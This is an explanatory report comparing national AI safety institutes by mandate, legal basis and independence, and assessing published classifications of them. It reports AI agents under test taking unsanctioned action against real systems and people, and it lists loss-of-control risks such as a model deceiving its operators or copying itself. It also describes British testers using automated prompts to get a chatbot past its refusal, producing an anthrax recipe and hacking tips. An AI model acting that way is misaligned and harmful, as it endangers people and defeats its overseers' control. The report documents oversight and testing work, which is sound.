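# Comparing national AI safety and oversight institutes by mandate, powers and independence

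## What are AI safety and oversight institutes, and which exist?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI for risks, whatever its official name. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and by December 2026 about a dozen governments had founded one or decided to. Most are part of a ministry or an existing agency, and they run experiments on AI models, publish research and write guidance.

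These institutes belong to a wider class of oversight bodies, which includes all public bodies formally tasked with testing, supervising or regulating AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union. Four in five of the governance bodies it mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. In those jurisdictions, AI is mostly an extra duty for existing regulators, while the institutes are new.

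AI safety institutes do a mix of jobs that governments seldom give to a single body. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists basic technical research, guidance for the public and private sectors, and tests of new models in cooperation with the companies that make them. CSIS argues that AI was developing too fast, with too many open questions, for governments to do without in-house staff for each of these jobs.

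### Frontier models, evaluations and early access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Because the frontier moves, legislators have settled on a measurable threshold, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets the threshold for its most demanding duties at 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Schwab and colleagues use the Californian threshold, which neither Mistral AI in France nor Cohere in Canada reaches, according to outside estimates of training compute. By that measure, neither country hosts a frontier developer, and most governments with a safety institute are testing products made by foreign companies.

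An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express, describes a test of safeguards in which four experts at the British institute asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the faults.

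Such attacks are called red-teaming. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan, 2025) lists three other kinds of evaluation: automated capability tests; "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model improves what a person can do; and tests of AI agents that act with some autonomy.

None of this certifies that a system is safe, and the British institute offers no such certificate. A test can prove that a weakness exists, but finding none may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas. Kore and Dhawan also report that researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, object that developers can train a model on the test questions, and that a small change to a product can alter its behaviour so much that earlier results no longer apply. Testing can also be dangerous. According to Schwab and colleagues, the British institute disclosed in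 July 2026 that AI agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people nineteen times in ten evaluation runs.

Pre-deployment access is a body's ability to test a model before its developer releases it, when finding a fault can still delay or change the release. The American institute gets this access through agreements with companies. In May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model is able to do even where an ordinary version would refuse to answer.

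Access by agreement can also end. In September 2026 the British institute said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports that month said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review ended. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

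### Why governments wanted their own testers

Before 2023, governments learned almost everything they knew about the most capable models from the firms selling them. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, objected that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, argues from the history of factory regulation that a government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the early mills, but they achieved little because the state had nobody to enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

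The factory inspectors had laws to enforce, whereas the AI Security Institute has expertise but no legal power to compel companies to share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. CSIS prefers to compare AI safety institutes to the US road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. Most manufacturers take part willingly because safety helps sell cars, and CSIS hoped that AI safety institutes would grow into a similar arbiter. But the road safety agency also sets national standards for vehicles, while most AI safety institutes run tests without setting standards.

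In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signatories of a letter urging Congress to authorise the American institute in law. A similar letter in July had argued that a public body could help smaller firms that cannot run rigorous tests in-house. The institute probably appeals to larger firms because a good result from a government laboratory reassures customers and a voluntary scheme imposes no duties.

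### From two institutes to a network of ten

The British institute grew out of a taskforce on foundation models, which the government set up in April 2023. Sunak obtained promises of early access to new models from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain announced the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in the first half of 2024. Some writers now call these institutes the "first wave".

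Cooperation between the institutes began bilaterally, with a memorandum of understanding that the American and British governments signed in April 2024. A month later, at the second AI summit, in Seoul, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding text, the Seoul Statement of Intent, referred to advancing the science of AI safety and making national approaches compatible, but set no goals or procedures. Germany and Italy had signed it and so seemed likely to join the network, but in September 2024 the US government announced that the last place would go to Kenya.

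The Network's first meeting took place in San Francisco in November 2024. According to NIST, the members brought more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, the results of a first joint testing exercise, and a common statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. The British government dates the Network from this meeting, while CSIS dates its launch from Seoul in May 2024, so both dates appear in the literature.

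A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (9 December 2025) announced the new name and listed Britain as coordinator. The ten members stayed the same: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

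The new name suits the Network's work. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) records that members completed their first joint guidance, a technical document for outside evaluators, at the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make two laboratories' results comparable, and ensure that a test draws out a model's best performance. Individual members took up harder questions. The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding material on biological or cyber attacks that others could misuse. The French institute advised testers with few resources to settle first which decision the test should inform.

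### What counts as an institute

Published counts of these institutes differ. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up bodies like the British one. That figure can hold only on a generous reading of the Network's membership, because its ten members include Britain and the EU, which is not a country. The New York Times report lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore alongside the two founders but omits South Korea.

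Governments have set up these institutes in very different ways. The British institute is a unit inside a ministry. Singapore designated an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its institute. France grouped several public laboratories and agencies under a common name. China's counterpart is an association of research groups, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, that together represent it abroad. The EU AI Office is a regulator that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it also contains an AI safety unit and belongs to the Network alongside institutes that are not regulators.

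Germany's new institute has a purely non-regulatory mandate, but it started with staff and capacity from two regulators, the Federal Office for Information Security, which regulates cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) calls this initial form a virtual institution. Interest groups had pressed for a clear separation from both agencies, arguing that AI companies cooperate more readily with a body that cannot punish them.

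This report counts a body as an AI safety institute if a national government or the EU has founded it, designated it or adopted it as its counterpart to the other institutes, and if its tasks include testing or studying advanced AI for risks. Its name and legal form don't matter, nor does whether it also regulates. A government decision that gives the body tasks is enough, so Germany is included. The new laboratory that the British government has promised is excluded for now, since TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* reports that its tasks and powers are still unknown. The institute for environmental uses of AI that Brazil announced in 2025 is also excluded. Regulators that do no technical testing still count as oversight bodies but are not in the table. Kenya is in the table only because it belongs to the Network.

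### The bodies in December 2026

The last column gives the date each row applies to. Where that is the founding date, the parent listed is the body's original one.

| Jurisdiction | Official name and earlier names | Founding date | Parent body | Statutory basis | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | None | November 2026 |
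| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, until autumn 2026) | November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | None in June 2026; bill before Congress | November 2026 |
| European Union | European AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision, with tasks under the AI Act | August 2026 |
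| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | February 2024 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute (the Digital Trust Centre) | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | None | May 2024 |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development | None | November 2024 |
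| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act, in force from January 2026 | January 2026 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | None | January 2025 |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | None | January 2025 |
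| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | No single parent | None | February 2025 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | November 2025 (announcement) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None | November 2025 |
| Germany | German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) | 8 June 2026 (decision) | Provisional core at two federal agencies | None; National Security Council decision | August 2026 |
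| Malaysia | Malaysian AI Safety Institute | 2026 (announcement) | Not yet clear | None | 2026 |
| Kenya | No institute of its own on joining the Network | – | – | – | November 2024 |

Only the European and South Korean bodies are backed by legislation, though politicians in both founding countries have talked of passing some. The British government once promised a bill that would have made its institute an arm's-length body, according to eWeek, but in 2026 the institute was still inside a ministry. A government reorganisation had abolished the technology department, its previous parent, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists the Cabinet Office as the parent, but the institute's own home page still listed the abolished department in October.

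Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced a bill to put the American centre into law, almost two years after the companies' letters. Sources differ on where the centre sits in government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) places it in NIST, as does NIST's own website. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department and says the White House had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office.

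### Why the name is a poor guide

Most of the renamings followed politics more closely than any change in daily work. The US Department of Commerce dropped "safety" from the American institute's name in June 2025. In late September 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order defined the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one does in federal law. By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using a second new name, CAISSI, probably because of the order.

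The significance of the British name change is more disputed. The government announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025 (AI Now Institute, *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, 2025). Ten days later, a minister told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). Kore and Dhawan, however, saw a fundamental shift of focus.

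Names can also mislead. The Canadian and American bodies shared the initials CAISI from June 2025 until autumn 2026. Malaysia's government announced an AI Safety Institute and, on the same day, gave a separate new agency, AI Malaysia Berhad, the role of national "AI Security Institute", according to the technology site Lowyat.NET in *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. The agency mainly coordinates AI policy across ministries, while the Safety Institute is responsible for assessments, testing and red-teaming. A search for safety institutes by name would miss the European AI Office, the only body in the table that can enforce a law on the developers of general-purpose models.

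## How have researchers classified them so far?

Four published classifications each cover several of these bodies. Three appeared between July and October 2024, when about seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or similar body. The most recent, from August 2026, covers twenty jurisdictions but leaves out the United States and China. Each classification has its own sorting rule, so the bodies grouped with a given institute sometimes differ greatly from one classification to another.

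A typology sorts cases into types by stated dimensions, and a good one should pass four tests. Every body should fit exactly one type, and two people who read the same documents should choose the same one. A body's type should stay the same after a change of government unless the new government actually changes its work. The type should also predict something that was not used to assign it, such as whether companies will hand over their models before release.

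### The "first wave"

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared seven jurisdictions, found that the bodies in the UK, the US and Japan closely resembled one another, and called them the first wave. All three were safety-focused, governmental and technical, and owed much to the Bletchley summit. Some writers now use the phrase more broadly, for every institute founded by the middle of 2024.

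"Safety" here refers to the serious risks of the most capable models, such as loss of human control and misuse in cyber-attacks or biology. Sector agencies are left to deal with AI's effects on their own sectors. Being governmental gives an institute money, legitimacy and probably some leverage, since a company that refuses to cooperate risks stricter rules later. "Technical" means the institute relies on specialist staff. The American institute, for example, hired Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI models on human feedback.

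Araujo and colleagues also listed three things that a first-wave institute is not. It is not a catch-all agency for AI, because they think general AI policy belongs with a ministry or several agencies. It is not a complex bureaucracy, because a small body of experts can keep up with a field that changes faster than most areas of policy. It is not a regulator, because powers over companies would bring more procedure and political conflict.

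Researchers have identified three core functions of AI safety institutes: research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations at the centre. Institutes work out how to measure a danger, such as a model's skill at hacking. The measurement can then become a standard procedure, which gives governments something specific to cooperate on with each other or with companies.

The other four jurisdictions fall outside the wave. The EU AI Office was "contemporaneous" but distinct, because it regulates. Singapore and Canada were potentially similar, but too little was known about them. France, which stressed innovation, might be the start of a new trend. The scheme therefore has one well-described type and several provisional groups. Araujo and colleagues called it a simplified snapshot.

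A month earlier, one of the three, Fort (2024), had defined the institutes slightly differently in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, as "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions". "State-backed" is looser than "governmental", and the difference matters for a body like Singapore's, a university centre. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that some institutes sit inside government departments while others are independent of government.

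### Sorting by role

A simpler approach is to classify the bodies by what they do. Alex Petropoulos did this for six bodies in September 2024, in the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. His four roles are research and development, standard-setting, international coordination and regulation. He took them from a study that was then forthcoming, probably the one by Araujo and colleagues. He gives the British and American institutes every role except regulation, and the EU AI Office every role except research and development. He gives the bodies in Japan, Singapore and France only research and development. He leaves out Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea because they had not yet announced enough detail.

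The Centre for Future Generations also separated institutes that governments built from scratch, such as Britain's, from those that grew out of existing bodies, such as the EU's and Singapore's. It linked this difference to two strategies. A reactive government gathers information about a technology so that it can respond quickly, whereas a proactive one chooses an outcome in advance and steers towards it. On this view, an institute lets a reactive government learn enough to become proactive later.

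Petropoulos concluded that the EU AI Office was not an AI safety institute because it differed so much from the others. It was the only one with regulatory powers and had the broadest scope, and the European Commission had designed it to enforce the AI Act before giving it the duties of a safety institute.

Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, suggest a simpler way to classify the EU, counting only Unit A3 of the AI Office, rather than the whole office, as the body that may play an institute's role. Their memo summarises a small expert workshop that an Oxford research group held under the Chatham House rule, which forbids naming who said what. Participants suggested that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate outside testers at home, while a network coordinated the same work internationally. They also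 discussed regional institutes and the handling of classified material.

Ziosi and colleagues list possible functions but do not assign existing bodies to types, so their list is hardly a typology. They do take a broader view than Araujo and colleagues of which bodies to include, counting the Chinese AI Safety Network among those that may play a similar role. Araujo and colleagues left it out because it appeared to have little government involvement, and because they could not tell whether its listed projects went beyond work its members would have done anyway.

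A later brief, *Looking ahead: Synergies between the EU AI Office and UK AISI* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), classifies relations between the two institutes by four levels of engagement: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. It recommends collaboration on standards and international engagement. Two bodies can work closely on one task and separately on another, which a single label for either body would not show.

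### Families of jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues started from legal texts instead of institutes. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers, each responsible for particular jurisdictions, searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that defined general-purpose AI or dealt with risks specific to it. From these they extracted every provision on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents.

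The result is 587 records, of which 382 are actual provisions and 205 are confirmed absences, meaning that a researcher completed the search for that subject and found nothing. This improves on most comparisons of AI policy, which do not distinguish subjects that nobody searched for from subjects that have no provisions. For 471 of the records, a language model proposed the codes and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

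On evaluation, the researchers grouped jurisdictions into four families:

- **Binding duties on developers.** The EU belongs here, because the AI Act obliges the developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them.
- **The state as evaluator.** In the UK, Japan and Canada the government builds the capacity to test, and companies take part by agreement.
- **Published methods without obligation.** Singapore and India publish guidance and testing tools that nobody has to use. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit even names specific technical attacks.
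- **Borrowed authority.** In Australia and the United Arab Emirates, the duties with any force come from a body that already had power over the addressee for other reasons, such as a central bank over the banks it licenses.

These families group jurisdictions rather than individual bodies. Australia's place depends largely on the rules that New South Wales sets for its own agencies, and hardly at all on Australia's national safety institute. In the same dataset, Schwab and colleagues separately coded 144 governance actors, recording each one's type, whether a government had created it for AI, whether its AI mandate covers one sector or all of them, and whether it has any enforcement powers. The largest groups were 53 ministries and departments and 33 sectoral regulators.

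The dataset's main limit is that it records legal form but not practice. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although it creates no legal duty. In Chile, the consumer agency only issued a recommendation on AI transparency, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. The researchers interviewed experts on only three jurisdictions, Canada, Chile and Japan, and in two of them practice was stronger than the law suggested. For the other seventeen they relied on written expert reviews, one of which revealed the same pattern in the United Arab Emirates.

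Safety institutes appear only if a legal or policy text in the sample names them, and their staff and budgets are not included. The researchers also excluded instruments on defence and national security, because many of them are unpublished. This leaves out part of the field in which security-focused institutes work. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU does well partly because the framework draws heavily on the EU AI Act.

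### Do the bodies fit, and would two coders agree?

The table compares the three classifications that sort bodies or jurisdictions into types. It includes only jurisdictions that have their own institute and appear in at least one of the classifications.

| Jurisdiction | Centre for Future Generations, September 2024 | Araujo and colleagues, October 2024 | Schwab and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
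| United Kingdom | Research, standards, coordination | First wave | State as evaluator |
| United States | Research, standards, coordination | First wave | Not covered |
| Japan | Research | First wave | State as evaluator |
| European Union | Regulation, standards, coordination | Contemporaneous but distinct | Binding duties on developers |
| Singapore | Research | Potentially similar | Published methods |
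| Canada | Not covered | Potentially similar | State as evaluator |
| France | Research | Potentially a new trend | No family named; EU law applies |
| Germany | Not covered | Not covered | No family named; EU law applies |
| India | Not covered | Not covered | Published methods |
| Australia | Not covered | Not covered | Borrowed authority |
| South Korea | Not covered | Not covered | No family named |

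Japan's institute is the hardest to classify. Research is a core function of the first-wave institutes, which include Japan's, but Araujo and colleagues report that the Japanese institute had announced it would do no research and development. The Centre for Future Generations lists research and development as the institute's only role. The two teams were working from the same facts, because Araujo and colleagues took most of their overview from Petropoulos. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the roles had no firm definitions. The Japanese institute planned to study evaluation methods, which one coder could call research and another standards work.

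Researchers also disagree about the British institute's work on standards. Petropoulos lists standard-setting among its roles, while Araujo and colleagues write that it helps to develop standards but leaves setting them to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. In Araujo and colleagues' overview of activities, evaluation is the only one that the British, American and Japanese bodies have in common.

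The four families fit better, but not completely. Schwab and colleagues explicitly place eight jurisdictions in a family. France and Germany presumably belong to the EU's family, and four other countries have bills that would put them in it too. Four more, according to the text, have no provisions on evaluation. That leaves Israel and South Korea without a family. South Korea's absence is odd, because the detailed findings describe its AI Basic Act as one of only two laws in the sample that impose a binding evaluation duty on the model's developer. The paper's abstract, however, states that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. The paper is also inconsistent about Taiwan, which the text lists among the four without evaluation provisions but the overview table credits with one.

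Some jurisdictions fit two families. Japan counts as a state evaluator, but its requirements get their force from government purchasing, which is one of the defining examples of borrowed authority. Singapore publishes non-binding methods, but its government has also undertaken to test frontier models itself, as the British government does.

One researcher coded each jurisdiction, so it is hard to say whether two coders would agree. A second had to validate a record only if it carried a low-confidence flag, and no record carried one at publication. Outside experts reviewed every jurisdiction's findings, which catches errors about the law but can't show whether two people would apply the categories the same way. The codes for bodies give some reason to doubt that they would. Nine bodies are coded as "dedicated AI regulators", but five of these are safety institutes with no enforcement powers,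 in the UK, Canada, Germany, India and Australia. The institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea and France do similar work but have a different code.

The simplest classifications record whether a country has an institute or similar body. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) has a table recording whether each jurisdiction has an AI governance institute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries by checklist, and one item is whether a national AI safety research institution, laboratory or dedicated research programme exists. Two coders would seldom disagree about such items, but the items provide little information, because a country with a large testing institute gets the same tick as one with a single research programme.

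### How the waves dated

The first-wave category became outdated faster than any of the other types, more because of politics than careless work. Its main trait was a focus on safety, but within eight months of publication the British and American governments had both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Canada's institute has since become the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, according to Schwab and colleagues.

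Accounts differ on how much the British institute's work changed. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), its mandate shifted twice in fifteen months, first from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns and then formally with the new name. British ministers deny that the priorities changed. Whether the institute still counts as "safety-focused" depends on the definition. Araujo and colleagues took theirs from the Bletchley Declaration, which already stressed cybersecurity and biotechnology, so a security institute can still qualify. A researcher who classified institutes by name would have moved the British one out of the type in February 2025, even if its staff were doing the same work.

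"Wave" also describes when a body was founded, which cannot change, so it is a poor guide to what the body is like now. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) still lists the same three first-wave members but describes the group in the past tense, saying first-wave institutes "were" safety-focused, governmental and technical.

The forecast of a second wave also proved inaccurate. Araujo and colleagues thought that France might start one at its summit in February 2025, with more emphasis on innovation and the benefits of AI. Instead, France founded an institute for evaluation and security. South Korea, India, Australia, Germany and other countries have since set up institutes, and the scheme has no category for them.

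The list of what an institute is not has held up better. It still fits two institutes that date from 2026. Germany's is not a regulator, and Malaysia's leaves general AI policy to a separate agency.

An institute's role can also change with the government. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations coded the American institute as an international coordinator. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the US withdrew from joint testing under the next administration, which would justify revising that entry. The weakness of the 2024 coding is that most entries recorded plans rather than completed work. Petropoulos noted that the only public work at the time was the British evaluations, some drafting of codes of practice and broad international coordination, and he warned that institutes' stated goals might differ from what they actually did.

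Schwab and colleagues' families are probably the most stable, because they depend on law. The British institute tested models by agreement under Rishi Sunak in 2023 and still does so under a different party, so the UK would have counted as a state evaluator throughout. A country can join the family with binding duties only by passing legislation, which is slow and can fail. Chile has had a bill before its legislature since 2024, but the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

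### Do the types predict anything?

First-wave institutes have differed widely in their access to unreleased models. One would expect the type to predict access, since Araujo and colleagues argued that an institute's place in government helps it negotiate. *Signals in the Noise* reports that the British institute has had more pre-release access than any other independent body. Japan's institute has the same three traits but planned to rely on other institutes' evaluations.

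Araujo and colleagues offered a better predictor in the same paper, though they did not use it to define a type. They distinguished "upstream" institutes, which develop tests, from "downstream" ones, which adopt them, and attributed the difference to money, talent and access to the leading companies. They expected the EU and Canada to stay downstream. Both are now trying to move upstream. The European Commission has promised to fund an evaluation capacity by 2027, and Canada has committed to expanding its institute. These are still plans, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

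The Centre for Future Generations suggested, based mainly on hiring, that institutes built from scratch move faster. The American institute appointed Christiano 74 days into its setup, while the EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after 104 days. But the pattern is weak even among the Centre's six cases. Singapore had converted an existing centre and had already red-teamed a frontier model, while the American and Japanese institutes, both new, were slower than the British one. The British institute also had far more money and a prime minister who wanted quick results, and six cases are too few to separate these causes.

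The four families predict whether anyone must act on a test result, but only because that criterion was already part of the rule for sorting institutes into families. Schwab and colleagues did test whether a country's overall power predicts its rules. They scored nineteen countries on economic, military, diplomatic and other indicators, and mostly found that it does not. Japan ranks third and has no binding provisions on general-purpose AI, while Brazil ranks twelfth and has eighteen. They found a better explanation in the fact that none of the jurisdictions hosts a frontier developer, so each regulates the users and sellers of AI that it can reach. This is plausible, but a condition shared by all twenty jurisdictions cannot explain the differences among them, and excluding the US and China left no jurisdictions with frontier developers for comparison.

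None of these classifications sorts bodies by independence. Araujo and colleagues worry that closeness to companies could make an institute less impartial, but think that its place inside government reduces the danger. Petropoulos lists each institute's parent department and funding. Schwab and colleagues record when a body was founded and by which instrument. None of them records who can dismiss a body's head or stop it from publishing a result. The White House's recent request for informal reports from the American centre's officials would not have changed the centre's type in either classification that covers the United States.

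## What is each body asked to do?

A mandate is the official statement of what a body should do, and about which AI systems and risks. To avoid disputes like the one over research at Japan's institute, a researcher can split each mandate into small parts and set a rule for classifying each part in advance. Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a similar approach to rate six AI governance arrangements, including the British institute. Rost applies the same six questions to every case and specifies what evidence would justify each rating, so a critic can point to the exact claim that is wrong. Rost was the only rater, though, and concedes that another analyst could decide borderline cases differently.

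### Rules for coding a mandate

Governments set mandates in documents of very different weight. British ministers presented theirs to Parliament as a policy paper, the US commerce secretary announced the American one in a press release, and Germany's came from a National Security Council decision. A coder should use the latest document in which a government assigns tasks to the body, record its date and keep the exact words beside each code. Forewords and speeches don't count unless they assign a task.

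Each possible item in a mandate is then coded as named, excluded or not mentioned. In February 2025 the British government announced that its institute would not focus on bias. The American statement of June 2025 does not mention bias. A yes-or-no code would treat the two alike, even though staff can take up a subject their mandate doesn't mention but not one it excludes.

The codes for systems are frontier models, all AI, and the government's own use of AI. Each body gets the narrowest code that covers every system the document assigns it to work on. No institute discussed here has government use as its main subject, and Britain deliberately kept it separate. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), the ministry kept the job of finding new uses for AI in the public sector when the taskforce became the institute.

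A risk counts if the document makes it a subject of the body's work, by name or by a clear example. The five codes for risks are weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control, bias and rights, and other social harms. The last covers harms such as manipulation, emotional dependence on chatbots and damage to schooling, which fit none of the other four. The British case shows why this code is necessary.

Each body's tasks are classed here as research, testing, standards, advice or supervision. Studying how to test counts as research, running a test on a particular model counts as testing, and writing down a method for others to follow counts as standards work. The Japanese institute's plan to study evaluation methods is therefore classed as research, whatever the institute called it. A task counts as supervision only if the body can act against a company that breaks a rule, and of these bodies only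 the EU AI Office can do so.

Competing aims are the hardest part to code, since nearly every government hopes AI will bring growth. Innovation, trade or national security should count as an aim only if the document gives the body a task that serves it. The British policy paper of 2023 argues that safer AI will lead to wider use, but it doesn't give the institute the task of promoting that use, so the code is "none". The 2025 press release that renamed the institute also announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic opportunities, but a separate Sovereign AI unit made that agreement, so it isn't part of the institute's mandate.

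### The mandates compared

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, defines the mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute was to work on the most advanced systems, including open-source ones. Its three core functions were to evaluate models, do basic safety research and exchange information with governments, companies and the public. It would not regulate or take responsibility for decisions to release a model.

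Early evaluations were to cover four areas:

- capabilities that could help attackers, such as skill in hacking or biology;
- effects on society, including privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of safeguards;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

This mandate covers a narrow range of systems and a wide range of risks. The American mandate of June 2025 is almost the reverse. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre deals with commercial AI systems in general, American and foreign, and its evaluations should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Two coders could easily disagree about whether this includes loss of control. "Such as" leaves the list open, but "demonstrable" was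 probably meant to discourage work on dangers that nobody has yet observed. Under the three-value rule the entry is "silent", with the quotation beside it so that others can object.

The American centre also has tasks that no British document gives the British institute. It should assess the state of international competition in AI, speak for the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Because these are assigned duties and not just hopes expressed in a foreword, trade and national competition both count as aims of the centre.

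The German institute's mandate was still changing in the summer of 2026. According to Pralle and colleagues, the National Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while the two agencies at the institute's core divide the work into security and safety. The digital ministry has since announced a second phase with more subjects and more staff. It also wants the institute to evaluate the opportunities as well as the risks of advanced AI, and to share security findings with business and civil society.

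The table applies the rules to the bodies with the most detailed documents.

| Body and date of document | Systems | Risks | Tasks | Other aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, November 2023 | Frontier | Weapons, cyber, loss of control, bias, other social harms | Research, testing, advice | None |
| UK, February 2025 | Frontier | Weapons, cyber, loss of control, crime; bias excluded | Research, testing, advice | National security |
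| US, June 2025 | All commercial AI | Weapons, cyber, foreign influence; silent on bias and loss of control | Research, testing, standards | National security, innovation, trade |
| US, November 2026 | As in 2025 | As in 2025 | As in 2025 | As in 2025 |
| Germany, August 2026 | Advanced models | Cyber; wider safety risks not yet specified | Testing, advice | Innovation |

Coders can say less about the other bodies. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed evaluations and the development of standards for Japan, research for Singapore and evaluations for Canada. For the EU AI Office, they listed codes of practice, regulation and evaluations, and described its mandate as much broader than the others' because it covers the whole European market for AI. Those entries are two years old and cover only tasks.

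Araujo and colleagues describe the debate that preceded India's institute as mainly concerned with AI's effects on health, education and agriculture, which would suggest a wider list of risks than the American one. South Korea's mandate rests on legislation, so a minister presumably could not rewrite it in a press release, as the American commerce secretary did with the US institute's mandate.

### A new name or new work?

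Governments have renamed several of these bodies, and ministers usually insist that either everything or nothing has changed. Readers can check by comparing the tasks in the last document before the renaming with those in the first one after it, noting what the government added, dropped or reworded. They can then look for signs of the change in the body's work, such as new teams, contracts or published tests.

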